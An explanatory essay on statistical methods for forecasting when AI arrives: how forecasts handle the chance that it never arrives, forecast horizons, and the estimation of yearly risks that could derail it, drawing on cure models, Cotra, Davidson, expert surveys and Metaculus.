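Medical statisticians developed mixture models to estimate how many cancer patients a treatment cures. In 1949 the physicist J. W. Boag divided patients into a cured fraction and a remainder whose survival times followed a lognormal distribution, and estimated both from the same records. Joseph Berkson and Robert Gage published a simpler version in 1952, with an exponential curve for the patients who are not cured. If p is the cured fraction and nobody dies of anything else, the share of patients still free of the disease is

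S(t) = p + (1 − p) exp(−rt).

The curve falls at first and then flattens at p. If we replace "relapse" with "arrival of AI" and p with π, the model becomes a forecast with a single arrival rate and a fixed share π of futures in which AI never arrives.

The statistician Vernon Farewell, who had helped to develop cure models, asked in a 1986 paper whether they were worth the risk. He advised using them only where there is strong scientific evidence that distinct groups exist, because fitting a cure model will usually produce an estimate of a cured fraction whether or not anyone is cured.

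### Never, or only very late?

Farewell's worry comes from an identification problem. Until the curve flattens, statisticians cannot tell from the data whether a group will never relapse or will relapse very late.

The worked baseline has no fixed share of futures in which AI never arrives. A rival forecast has the same fast world, but half of its slow worlds never reach the milestone, and the other half have an arrival rate of 7.3% a year instead of the baseline's 3%. Overall, 25% of the rival's futures never reach the milestone.

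| | Worked baseline | Rival with a 25% never share |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival by year 5 | 45.8% | 46.5% |
| By year 10 | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| By year 30 | 79.7% | 72.2% |
| By year 50 | 88.8% | 74.4% |
| Eventually | 100% | 75% |

Over the first ten years, the two curves never differ by more than 0.7 percentage points. If they described relapses in a trial with 1,000 patients, the random error at year five would be about 1.6 points, so doctors could not tell the curves apart after ten years of follow-up, though they probably could after thirty. A curve that has been flat for some time can fall again if a group of patients relapses late, so doctors can never be entirely sure they have seen the plateau.

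AI forecasters have one world to observe rather than 1,000 patients, and all they can observe is that the milestone has not been reached yet. That observation cannot determine the share of futures in which AI never arrives, so forecasters have to base the share on an argument about what is possible. It is therefore a judgment, even when it comes out of a fitted model. The choice hardly affects the forecast for the next ten years, as long as the forecaster adjusts the rest of the forecast to match. It greatly affects the 90th percentile, which is 53.6 years in one of these forecasts and does not exist in the other.

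### An unknown number of routes

Another formula with a never share came out of cancer research in the 1990s:

S(t) = exp(−θF₀(t)).

In its original setting, the number of cancer cells left after treatment has a Poisson distribution with mean θ. Each cell grows into a detectable tumour after a random time with distribution F₀, and the patient relapses when the first tumour appears. The number of tumours that have appeared by time t is then also Poisson, with mean θF₀(t), so the chance of none is exp(−θF₀(t)). In the long run F₀ reaches 100%, so the cured fraction is exp(−θ), the chance that the treatment left no cancer cells.

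For AI, the cells become possible routes to the milestone, perhaps larger language models, brain emulation or some method that nobody has thought of. AI arrives when the first workable route is complete, and never arrives if no route is workable. If AI never arrives in 23.1% of futures, the average number of workable routes is θ = 1.46.

In the routes model, F₀ describes when a single route is complete, whereas in the mixture model it describes when AI arrives, if it does. Having several routes makes an early finish more likely. Using the worked baseline for each route gives a 48.9% chance of arrival by year five, 58.7% by year ten and 68.9% by year thirty. The median is 5.3 years, earlier than the baseline's 6.0 despite the 23.1% chance that AI never arrives. Using a forecast for AI as a whole in this formula makes the predicted arrival too early, because that forecast already allows for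 all the routes.

With suitable inputs, both formulas can produce the same curve, but they respond differently when an input changes. If half of the routes are dead ends, θ falls to 0.73 and the never share rises to 48.1%. The median among the futures in which AI arrives also rises from 2.9 to 4.1 years, because the first success tends to come later when there are fewer routes. In the mixture model, raising π from 23.1% to 48.1% leaves that median at 6.0 years.

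The routes model therefore suits a forecaster who doubts particular approaches, while the mixture model suits one whose doubts apply to every approach at once. Real routes to AI fall between these two cases. They share chips, researchers and ideas, so they are more likely to fail together than the Poisson formula implies.

### What "never" can mean

Forecasters use "never" for at least three different things, and a fixed share is right for only one of them.

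**AI may be technically impossible.** This is already either true or false, and no event in the coming years will change it. It therefore makes sense to model this possibility as a fixed share of futures, perhaps only in the slow world.

**Something permanently prevents AI.** A yearly risk fits better, except for a cause that is already settled today.

**The methods in the model don't reach AI.** People may still find other methods, so this case should be modeled as an additional world with a low arrival rate, not as a share of futures in which AI never arrives. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% weight to the worked baseline and 10% to the case in which every method it covers fails. If AI never arrives in that 10%, there is no 90th percentile. If other methods give those futures a 1% chance of AI each year, the 90th percentile is 72 years. The probability of arrival within ten years differs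 by about one percentage point between the two versions.

A forecaster can have all of these doubts at once. With a 5% chance that AI is impossible and a 2% yearly risk of permanent derailment otherwise, the ten-year probability is 0.95 × 56.8% = 54.0%, and AI eventually arrives in 73.0% of futures. Combining the two risks into one "never" figure loses the timing information that distinguishes them.

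### Cotra's remaining 10%

The most influential timeline forecast of the early 2020s had a fixed share of the "other methods" kind. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report written at Open Philanthropy, Cotra (2020) estimated when AI developers could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. That depends on how much computation the training would take with 2020 algorithms, which she estimated using six hypotheses drawn from biology. The lowest estimate is based on the computation a human brain performs while growing up, and the highest on the computation performed by all animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution.

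Cotra gave the six hypotheses a combined weight of 90%. The remaining 10% is the probability that training would take more computation than even the evolution hypothesis predicts. She thought 25% would also be defensible, but did not see how anyone could defend 50% or more.

Her main argument is that AI had already learned some of the abilities that evolution selected for, such as recognising objects and controlling movement, with a tiny fraction of evolution's computation. By her estimate, training AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft II, used less computation than animals' nervous systems performed in one second of evolutionary history. If AI needed as much computation as evolution did, AlphaStar should be no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons. She adds that evolution was wasteful, with needlessly large populations and a very noisy signal of which animals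 were fitter. She also argues that hardly any experts have considered a training run almost twenty orders of magnitude larger than anyone could afford, so she doubts they can be confident that one would fail.

This argument is about how much computation is enough, so it doesn't help estimate when AI would arrive if the evolution hypothesis were too low. Cotra's chart includes a seventh curve for this possibility to keep the plotting software from scaling the other six up to 100%. She calls it a "dummy distribution" and placed it arbitrarily. In the timeline calculation, she assumes that if none of the hypotheses holds, transformative AI will not arrive this century, an assumption she describes as somewhat conservative.

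Up to 2100 her forecast is therefore a mixture model with π = 10%. She makes no claim about later years, and reading the 10% as the probability that AI *never* arrives would go well beyond what she wrote. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* summarises the report's results as a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Without the 10%, the probability by 2100 would be about 89% and the median would be perhaps two or three years earlier. Half of the 20% chance that AI has not arrived by 2100 therefore comes from the possibility that all six hypotheses fail, and half from the chance of arrival after 2100 under those hypotheses. Raising the 10% to 25%, which she considers a defensible alternative, would cut the probability by 2100 to about 67% and push the median into the 2060s.

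Even "not this century" may be too strong. In a 2021 interview with Filan, host of the AXRP podcast, Cotra explained that the model estimates when enough computation will be affordable and uses that date as a proxy for arrival. Developers might get there sooner by another path, such as combining many specialised systems, or later because they lack suitable training data. Karnofsky discusses the objection that today's methods could never learn to reason as people do, however large the training run. He thinks it may be correct, but that it would make the forecast too early only if researchers could not make the missing breakthroughs within several decades. He also notes that the report is probably too conservative about dates more than fifty years away. AI should therefore arrive before 2100 in some of the 10% of futures.

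Cotra did not try to model outside events that might halt AI research. A reader who worries about wars or bans can add the full risk of these events to Cotra's forecast without double counting, because the 10% covers only technical doubt.

Cotra's median now looks too late, but not because of the 10%. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, and most current estimates lie between the late 2020s and the 2040s. The essay attributes most of the error to progress in algorithms, which Cotra expected to make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Because of this and smaller errors, she expected the effective computation available for training to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. When the analyst John Crox put the corrected growth rates into a 2023 extension of her model,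 it gave a date of 2030.

By 2022 Cotra had moved her own median to about 2040. In Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026), she gave about a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research by the end of that year, with no people involved. According to Astral Codex Ten, those who still expect AI to take much longer mostly believe that the current approach will prove fruitless. Cotra's 2020 forecast set aside 10% for roughly this possibility. It has become harder to believe as the approach has kept working, but it was a minor input even in 2020. Removing it would have brought the median forward by two or three years, and the forecast was about twenty years too late.

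### Davidson's impossible AGI

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, published a year after Cotra's report, her colleague Tom Davidson gives explicit weight to the hypothesis that AI is impossible. He asks what someone should believe if they know only how much effort has gone into AI research since 1956 and that it has not yet produced AGI. He defines AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He treats each year of research as a trial with an unknown chance of success, starting from a guess about the first year's chance.

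In every version of this model, AGI eventually arrives if research continues without limit. Davidson thinks AGI is feasible in principle but allows that he may be wrong, so he tests the effect of a 20% initial weight on "AGI is impossible". By 2020 that weight has grown, because 64 years have passed without AGI, as the hypothesis predicts.

| Chance of AGI in the first year of research | AGI by 2036, no weight on "impossible" | AGI by 2036, 20% initial weight | Weight on "impossible" by 2020 |
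|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 1.2% | 21% |
| 1 in 300 | 4.2% | 3.2% | 23% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.9% | 6.3% | 29% |
| 1 in 50 | 12% | 7.9% | 37% |
| 1 in 10 | 18% | 5.9% | 67% |

Each row follows the mixture formula, with the 2020 weight as π. In the second row, for instance, (1 − 0.23) × 4.2% = 3.2%.

The last column shows the identification problem in a real forecast. Every row uses the same history and the same initial 20%, yet the never share ends up between 21% and 67%, depending on how soon the forecaster expected AGI if it was possible. Someone who gave it a 1 in 10 chance in the first year has to explain why it still hasn't arrived, and the only explanation in the model is that AGI is impossible. As a result, a forecaster who starts with 1 in 10 ends up *less* confident of AGI by 2036 than one who starts with 1 in 50. Davidson finds such large shifts towards impossibility implausible,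 and takes them as a strong reason to start below 1 in 20.

Davidson's central estimate uses an initial weight of 10% on impossibility, and his most pessimistic estimate uses 20%. He explains in a footnote that he increased the weight to also cover the view that AGI requires so many independent achievements that a century of work has a negligible chance of producing it. On that view, AGI is possible but would arrive extremely late. A single weight can cover both cases in a forecast that stops at 2100, but anyone who extends the forecast by several centuries has to separate them.

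Davidson also warns that his table may exaggerate the effect of allowing for impossibility. A forecaster who chooses the first year's chance by asking how likely AGI seemed within a certain period may already have taken into account that it might be impossible. Adding a separate weight for impossibility would then count the same doubt twice, unless the forecaster also raises the first year's chance to compensate.

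The central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Removing the chance that AGI is impossible would raise the 2100 estimate by only two or three percentage points. Davidson calculated that the 2036 estimate should fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025. That year has passed without AGI, so the model now implies a chance of less than 5% by 2036, while many forecasters think AGI is more likely than not by then.

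The conflict arises because the model is based on the years of failure and leaves out how much AI can already do. Davidson intended it as a starting point to be revised with other evidence, and noted that it is less useful when researchers can measure their progress. His later work used such evidence. He also produced the 2023 extension of Cotra's model that Crox recalculated, and its original median was 2043.

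### "Never" as a survey answer

In a survey in 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked experts when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. For each probability, respondents could give a year or tick a box marked "never". Müller and Bostrom told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so wars and collapse should not have influenced their answers.

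| Probability of such a machine | Median year | "Never" answers, out of 170 | Implied never share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2 (1.2%) | At least 90% |
| 50% | 2040 | 7 (4.1%) | At least 50% |
| 90% | 2075 | 28 (16.5%) | At least 10% |

In the last row, one expert in six ticked "never" for 90%. This means they think the probability that AI has arrived will never reach 90%, not that AI will never arrive. An expert who is 85% sure that AI will arrive by 2050, and thinks it never will if it hasn't by then, should tick "never".

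Together, the three rows limit how large the average never share can be. If the respondents were consistent, the never share was at least 90% for two of them, between 50% and 90% for five, between 10% and 50% for 21, and at most 10% for the other 142. The average is about 4% if every respondent is at the bottom of their range and about 18% if every respondent is at the top. The survey is therefore compatible with both Cotra's 10% and a much smaller figure.

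Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages, so the median of 2075 for the 90% question presumably describes only the experts who named a year. This is the same mistake as dropping simulation runs in which AI never arrives. Counting "never" as later than every named year corrects the median. With 170 respondents, the median should be the 85th earliest answer. That is at about the 60th percentile of the 142 experts who named a year for 90%, rather than the 50th, so the true median is probably later than 2075. For the 50% question, it is at the 52nd percentile of the named years, so the median of 2040 would hardly change. The same correction doesn't work for the survey's mean of 2183 for the 90% question, because a single "never" makes the mean infinite.

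The year 2022 passed without such a machine, which should happen nine times out of ten when a date is given a 10% probability. The 2040 date has held up better than Cotra's more elaborate forecast and lies within the range that Astral Codex Ten gives for current estimates. Nobody can yet score the "never" answers. The arrival of AI would be strong evidence against the two experts who put its probability at 10% or less, but not against most of the 28, who thought it more likely than not.

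## Probability beyond the last forecast year

A forecaster who doesn't want to estimate the chance of no arrival can give probabilities only up to some date, the forecast horizon, and leave the remaining probability unassigned. Stopping early is reasonable because a model that extends a trend becomes less trustworthy the further it runs. In a footnote to its December 2025 model, the AI Futures Project suggests guessing that a trend will last about as long as it already has. The group would not confidently extrapolate METR's trend for thirty years, although some of its simulation runs continue into the 2050s and beyond.

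The unassigned probability covers both late arrival and no arrival. With a horizon of 24 years, which takes a forecast made in December 2026 to December 2050, the worked baseline looks like this:

| | No interruptions | 2% yearly risk of permanent derailment |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival by year 24 | 75.6% | 67.8% |
| Arrival after year 24 | 24.4% | 9.1% |
| No arrival | 0% | 23.1% |
| Total beyond the horizon | 24.4% | 32.2% |

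The totals in the last row differ by only eight percentage points, but the remaining probability in the first forecast is all for arrival after the last forecast year, while most of it in the second is for no arrival at all. A reader who sees only the first and last rows can't tell whether the remainder is mostly late arrival or no arrival.

### What a reader can still work out

The horizon does not affect a percentile that the cumulative probability reaches by the last forecast year. This covers both medians, 6.0 and 6.7 years, and the 75th percentile in the forecast without interruptions, which falls at year 23. The 90th percentile exists only in the forecast without interruptions, but it would appear as "after year 24" in both forecasts.

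The mean cannot be calculated, because it depends on what happens after the horizon. A forecaster who wants an average can count every arrival beyond the horizon as 24 years. Medical statisticians call the resulting average a restricted mean, and it equals the area under the survival curve up to the horizon. It is 10.2 years without interruptions and 11.2 years with the yearly risk.

The never share can be anything from zero to the full remainder. A reader who adds a yearly risk to someone else's forecast can narrow this range. The probability of arrival by year 24, 67.8%, depends only on baseline arrivals before year 24, so the reader can calculate it without knowing the tail. The other 32.2% has two parts. In 15.1% of futures, neither arrival nor derailment has happened by year 24 (the 24.4% baseline remainder multiplied by a 61.9% chance of 24 years without derailment). In the other 17.1%,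 derailment has come first. The never share must therefore lie between 17.1% and 32.2%, depending on what happens in the undecided futures. Calculating its actual value, 23.1%, requires the tail.

Delays also cannot move an arrival from after the horizon to before it, because they only make arrivals later. A reader can therefore apply a random delay or a stop-start model to a forecast that ends in 2050 and get correct probabilities for every date up to 2050.

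### Dropping the remainder

The worst way to handle the remainder is to discard it and scale the rest up to 100%. In the worked baseline, this means dividing every cumulative probability by 75.6%. The median falls from 6.0 years to about 3.5, and the 90th percentile from 53.6 to 15.5. These figures are correct if AI is assumed to arrive within 24 years, but people usually want a forecast without that assumption.

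The rescaled median also depends on where the forecaster happened to stop:

| Horizon | Rescaled median of the worked baseline |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.5 years |
| 24 years | 3.5 years |
| 50 years | 4.7 years |
| 100 years | 5.7 years |
| None | 6.0 years |

So two forecasters with identical beliefs could publish medians more than two years apart because one ended the forecast at 10 years and the other at 50. Rescaling also makes a risk of derailment seem to bring AI sooner. Adding the 2% yearly risk lowers the rescaled median at the 24-year horizon from 3.5 years to 3.1.

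Statisticians call an observation *censored* if they know only that the event had not happened when they stopped watching. Data are *truncated* if cases beyond the limit never enter the records. In the 1980s, researchers studying how long AIDS took to develop after an infected blood transfusion had a truncated sample because their records covered only people who were already ill. Someone infected in 1984 could appear in records from 1986 only if the illness took less than two years to develop. Treating those records as complete made AIDS seem to develop much faster than it did.

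A forecast that stops at a horizon is censored, which means AI may still arrive later, at a date the forecast doesn't give. Rescaling treats the forecast as truncated, which leaves out those later outcomes. A program makes the same mistake if it ends each simulation run in 2050 and takes the median of only the runs in which AI arrived. It should keep the unfinished runs and count them as "after 2050".

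### Ranges that end "after 2050"

Several of the 80% intervals that Lifland and Jurkovic published in April 2025 end "after 2050". The upper end is the 90th percentile, so more than 10% of the probability in these forecasts falls after 2050. Lifland's all-things-considered interval originally ended in 2050, and a correction four days later changed this to "after 2050".

A 90th percentile of 2050 leaves at most a 10% probability of no arrival. Changing it to "after 2050" removed that limit. With a median of 2030, the probability left beyond 2050 could then be anything from just over 10% to 50%, and any part of it could be no arrival.

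When Lifland updated the two models in May, he gave 90th percentiles of 2052 for the time-horizon model and 2095 for benchmarks-and-gaps. The April notation would have shown both as "after 2050". A specific date is more informative, but it commits the forecaster to at least 90% confidence that AI eventually arrives. A reader who thinks there is a 20% chance that AI never arrives therefore can't adopt the 2095 date without changing the forecast or accepting a condition that rules out most causes of no arrival.

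Kokotajlo's December 2025 forecast gives a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. His probability that AGI never arrives is therefore at most 6%, and it is lower if he thinks AGI could still arrive later. How the 6% is split between late arrival and no arrival makes no difference for dates before 2050. The split starts to matter at the 95th percentile, which exists only if at least one of the six percentage points is for arrival after 2050. The worked baseline leaves four times as much probability beyond roughly the same date, so the split matters much more there.

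### A median that assumes arrival this century

A survey can also ask separately whether AI will arrive by the horizon and, if so, when. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) does this with a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

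The median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. *If* that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. To get probabilities without the condition, a reader multiplies by 80%:

| Year | Probability if AGI comes before 2100 | Probability overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
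| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall probability of AGI by 2050, the headline year, is about 40%, not 50%. It reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, in about 2057 assuming a straight line between the published points. The overall probability does not reach 90% before 2100.

This conversion is rough because it combines medians from two questions. An expert who is nearly certain of AGI this century probably also expects it earlier than a colleague who gives it a 50% chance. The accurate method is to multiply each panelist's conditional forecast by that panelist's own probability of AGI this century before combining the results.

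The remaining 20% also covers cases other than late arrival and no arrival, because the question depends on agreement among panelists, who might still be arguing about the definition long after such a system exists. So 20% is only an upper limit on the probability that the median expert gives to the system never arriving.

The institute handled truncation properly because it published the one number that readers need to undo it. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so their overall probability by 2047 is about 40% as well. In an earlier tournament by the same institute, described in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, superforecasters gave a 1% chance by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and roughly three quarters by 2100 that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Those figures only place the median somewhere in the second half of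 the century. If one ignores the different definitions, the superforecasters' probability for mid-century has about doubled, from 20.5% to about 40%. Comparing 20.5% with the conditional 50% would exaggerate the change.

### Open and closed bounds on Metaculus

On the forecasting platform Metaculus, people answer "when" questions by drawing a probability distribution over a range of dates. If the upper bound is closed, all of the probability has to go inside the range. With a closed bound at year 24, a forecaster who believed the worked baseline would have to rescale it, and the site would show a median of about 3.5 years. An open bound lets the forecaster put probability beyond the range, and the site shows that share in a separate row. Metaculus' *Question writing* guide recommends open bounds if there is even a small chance of an outcome outside the range.

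A question with an open upper bound can resolve before anyone knows whether the event will ever happen. Metaculus asked when SpaceX's Super Heavy booster would fly, with an upper bound of March 29, 2022. The booster had not flown by then, so the question resolved as later than that date. It flew in April 2023, but the resolution would have been the same if SpaceX had scrapped it.

The upper bound for AGI is much later. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) lets forecasters choose any date up to the end of 2199 or put probability beyond it. When the community's median was July 2032, the community put 1.4% beyond 2199. In a more recent version of the forecast, the median is November 2030, with quartiles of March 2028 and October 2036.

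Taken at face value, the 1.4% is a very strong claim, because it allows at most a 1.4% total chance that a war, ban, collapse or technical barrier will prevent AGI forever. In the worked baseline, so small a chance that AGI never arrives would require a yearly risk of permanent derailment below 0.1%.

I would not put much weight on the probability forecasters assign beyond the last year, because they have little reason to get it right. Nobody who answers today will be alive in 2199 to receive a score, and in some futures without AGI, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. The software may also have made this probability less reliable. According to Metaculus' *Numerical question updates*, forecasters at one time couldn't set the share beyond the bound directly, because the site calculated it from the tail of the curve they had drawn. They can now combine up to five curves and push one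 of them past the bound, but this takes deliberate effort.

### Survey curves that always reach 100%

The surveys of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues let respondents leave probability unassigned, and the analysis then assigns it to late arrival. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), 2,778 researchers answered questions about AI milestones. Half gave the number of years until a milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half gave the probability of reaching a milestone within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years.

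Either way, each answer consists of three points. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution, a curve for waiting times with two adjustable parameters, to each respondent's points and then average the curves of all respondents. The survey series has used this method since *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Every gamma curve approaches 100% over time, so no respondent's fitted curve can include a chance of no arrival.

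Some researchers tried to express a chance of no arrival by typing "never" or "infinity" instead of a number of years. Grace and colleagues replaced these answers with 100,000,000 years and found that the exact number didn't matter. Suppose a researcher gives 10% within five years, 50% within 33 years, and "never" for 90%. An exponential curve with a rate of 2.1% a year, which is one kind of gamma curve, passes through the first two points and is indistinguishable from 100% long before year 100,000,000. Its error at the third point is ten percentage points whether the replacement is a million years or a billion. The third point therefore has no effect on the best fit, which reaches 90% after about 110 years even though the researcher answered "never".

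In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) noticed the same behaviour in the real data. When a gamma curve can't match all three points, it sometimes fits two exactly and completely misses the third, which is always the 10% or 90% point.

Recording "never" as 100 million years probably did little harm to the published averages, because few researchers typed "never". Adamczewski reports that the mean answer for a 90% chance of automating all occupations was about a million years, which is consistent with about 1% of answers being recorded as 100 million years and the rest being ordinary numbers. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, one expert in six ticked a box marked "never" for the 90% chance. The surveys are a decade apart and differ in their samples and definitions, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many people will say "never" only if the form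 offers it.

The fixed periods cause more trouble. Researchers gave all occupations an average chance of about 25% of becoming fully automatable within 50 years. They gave no information about the other 75%, and the gamma curves treat all of it as later arrival. The survey's overall median for this milestone is 2116, more than 40 years after the last date for which this half of the respondents gave a probability. The 80% point is 2843, which is hardly anyone's considered view. The better-known median of 2047, for machines that can do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, is better supported because it falls within the 40 years that this question covered.

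Adamczewski also replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points, and the averages barely changed. This is good evidence that poor fits did not distort the main results. It can't show how much of the unassigned probability is "never", because respondents did not say.

The way researchers combine individual curves can also hide the probability that AI never arrives. Adamczewski prefers the median respondent to the average, though with very low confidence. Suppose 80% of respondents are certain that AI will arrive by 2100 and 20% are certain it never will. The average probability levels off at 80%, but the median reaches 100%, which leaves no chance that AI never arrives.

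### Could interruptions explain the 69-year gap?

The gap between 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations is odd, because a machine that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". Grace and colleagues mention this assumption as a possible cause of the gap, alongside differences in wording and the examples respondents considered first.

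The percentiles that Adamczewski calculated allow a rough test:

| | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, assuming no disruption | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, no such assumption | 2051 | 2116 | 2843 |

Suppose respondents had the same technical forecast in mind for both questions, and disruption prevents AI in a fixed share of futures. That share would have to be nearly 40% to lower the probability for tasks by 2116 from slightly above 80% to 50%. But it would delay the year when the probability reaches 20% only to about 2038, not 2051. A yearly risk of disruption would delay it even less. Fear of permanent disruption may explain some of the gap between the two questions, but not plausibly most of it.

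Nevertheless, readers mostly see the forecast that assumes no disruption. Adamczewski found that of 20 articles citing the survey, six gave only the median for tasks, one gave both medians and 13 gave neither. A recent RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), gives both medians in its summary but doesn't mention that the earlier one assumes no disruption.

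### What to report

Adamczewski advises against reducing a forecast to its median and suggests giving at least two points, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. If a forecast stops at a certain year, one of the points should be for that year, so that readers can see how much probability lies beyond it.

The forecaster should then divide the remainder between late arrival and no arrival, even if only as a rough range, or say that they have not. Percentiles should cover all futures, including those in which AI never arrives. The forecaster should write "after 2050" for any percentile beyond the horizon and "none" for any at which they believe AI never arrives. If a date assumes arrival within some period, the same sentence should give the probability of arrival in that period.

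For the worked baseline with a 2% yearly risk, a complete statement could read "57% by year 10, 68% by year 24, 9% after year 24 and 23% never, with a median of 6.7 years and no 90th percentile."

Surveys should also ask for the probability that the milestone is *never* reached. The question would take respondents a few seconds to answer, and it would provide a number that a fitted curve can't.

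## Estimating rates, lengths and shares

After choosing how to represent interruptions, a modeller still needs numbers, and evidence seldom comes in the form the models require. A forecasting site may give the chance of a war before 2030, a historian can count past pandemics, and there is no record of a worldwide ban on AI. Each case needs a different method for estimating a yearly rate, and even a good estimate of the average rate doesn't determine the never share.

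### From a probability to a yearly rate

If an event has probability P over t years and a constant rate λ, then exp(−λt) = 1 − P, so

λ = −ln(1 − P)/t.

A 10% chance over five years is a rate of about 2.1% a year, and a 30% chance of derailment over twenty years is about 1.8% a year. Dividing each probability by the number of years gives 2.0% and 1.5%, which are too low because fewer futures remain at risk each year. The formula 1 − exp(−λt) converts a rate back into a probability over any other period, so 1.8% a year is an 8.5% chance over five years. Health economists convert probabilities the same way. *Cost-Utility Analysis of Venous Thromboembolism Prophylaxis Strategies*, for example, turns two-year probabilities of complications from blood clots into one-year probabilities.

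A forecast for two dates can also show whether the rate is constant. The user casens (2022) opened a Metaculus question on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and in November 2025 its page also displayed a related forecast by 90 people, who gave a full-scale blockade a 40% chance before 2030 and 70% before 2035. The first figure implies a rate of about 12% a year. Of the 60 futures in 100 that reach 2030 without a blockade, half have one in the next five years, which is a rate of 14% a year. These rates are close enough that a constant rate describes the forecast fairly well. Dividing the 30 extra percentage points by five years would give 6% a year and wrongly suggest that the forecasters expected the danger to fade.

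These are rates of blockades, not of interruptions to AI. If one blockade in four stopped progress towards the milestone, the rate of interruption would be 3–3.5% a year.

### Adding causes together

Independent risks can be combined by adding their yearly rates. Suppose war has a 30% chance of derailing AI within twenty years and regulation has a 20% chance. The chance of escaping both is 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%, so the combined risk is 44%, not the 50% that adding the probabilities would give. The corresponding rates are 1.8% and 1.1% a year, and their sum, 2.9%, gives the same 44% over twenty years.

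Adding the rates overstates the combined rate if the causes overlap. Suppose wars derail AI at a rate of 1.2% a year and bans at 0.8%, but half of the bans come in response to a war that has already derailed it. Those bans add no risk, so the combined rate is 1.6% rather than 2.0%. In the worked baseline, this lowers the never share from 23.1% to 19.9%. Even if the amount of overlap is unknown, the combined rate lies between the largest single rate, here 1.2%, and the sum, here 2.0%.

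### Counting past events

When an event has happened many times, the obvious estimate of its yearly rate is the number of events divided by the number of years. A standard dataset lists 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, or about one every two years. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) finds that their starting dates are statistically indistinguishable from those a constant yearly rate would produce, as the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson had proposed.

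Most of these wars were far too small to affect a global industry, so the estimate depends on the minimum size of war the modeller counts. According to the same work, 51 of the wars had at least 7,061 battle deaths, and their sizes fit a power law in which a war with at least that many deaths has a 30% chance of having at least ten times that number. The fitted curve implies a yearly rate of about 2% for wars with over a million battle deaths and 0.6% for those with over ten million. The 2% rate may still include wars that wouldn't interrupt AI. Intel launched the first commercial microprocessor during the Vietnam War, which was among the largest in the dataset.

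A constant worldwide rate of war also doesn't imply a constant rate for two particular countries. Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval*, find that the gaps between conflicts of the same two states follow a power law. Under such a law, the longer two states have been at peace, the lower their yearly risk of a new conflict. Both findings can hold, because irregularly timed conflicts between many pairs of states can add up to a nearly constant total. But a modeller estimating the risk of a war between the US and China shouldn't simply use a share of the worldwide rate.

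### Events that have never happened

Dividing the number of events by the number of years gives a rate of zero for an event that has never occurred, which is plainly too confident. The classic remedy is Laplace's rule of succession. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of the event, and starts by considering every chance from 0 to 100% equally likely. After n trials with S events, the chance of an event in the next trial is

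(S + 1)/(n + 2).

This amounts to adding one imaginary trial with an event and one without. After 70 years with no event, the chance of an event in the next year is 1/72, or 1.4%. The chance of at least one in the next twenty years is 22%, slightly less than a constant 1.4% a year would give, because each further year without an event lowers the estimate.

The choice of a year as the trial length is arbitrary. It makes little difference with a 70-year record, where the twenty-year chance is 20.0% if a trial is a decade and 22.2% if it is a month. It matters much more with a short record. *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of a region with no earthquake in ten years of measurements. The chance of one in the next ten years is 33% if a trial is a decade and 48% if it is a year. With no record, the results are absurd, because the rule always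 gives the first trial a 50% chance, however short the trial is. Davidson points out that it would have given a 91% chance of AGI within the first ten years of AI research with yearly trials, or 99% with monthly trials.

Sevilla and Erdil remove the dependence on the unit by dividing the record into ever shorter trials. In the limit, the chance of no event in the next t years, after T years without one, is

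1/(1 + t/T).

After 70 years without an event, this gives a 1/71 chance of one in the next year and a 50% chance of one within the next 70. Ord's forecaster, who spreads belief evenly over all constant rates, gets the same formula. If the record contains S events, the chance of no event becomes (1 + t/T) raised to the power −(S + 1).

A modeller who starts the record at the first known event shouldn't count that event, because a record chosen this way is bound to contain it. For example, Sevilla and Erdil find three pandemics in Wikipedia's list that killed over 3% of the world's population, the earliest in the second century. Leaving out the first lowers the estimated chance of another within twenty years from 4.2% to 3.2%.

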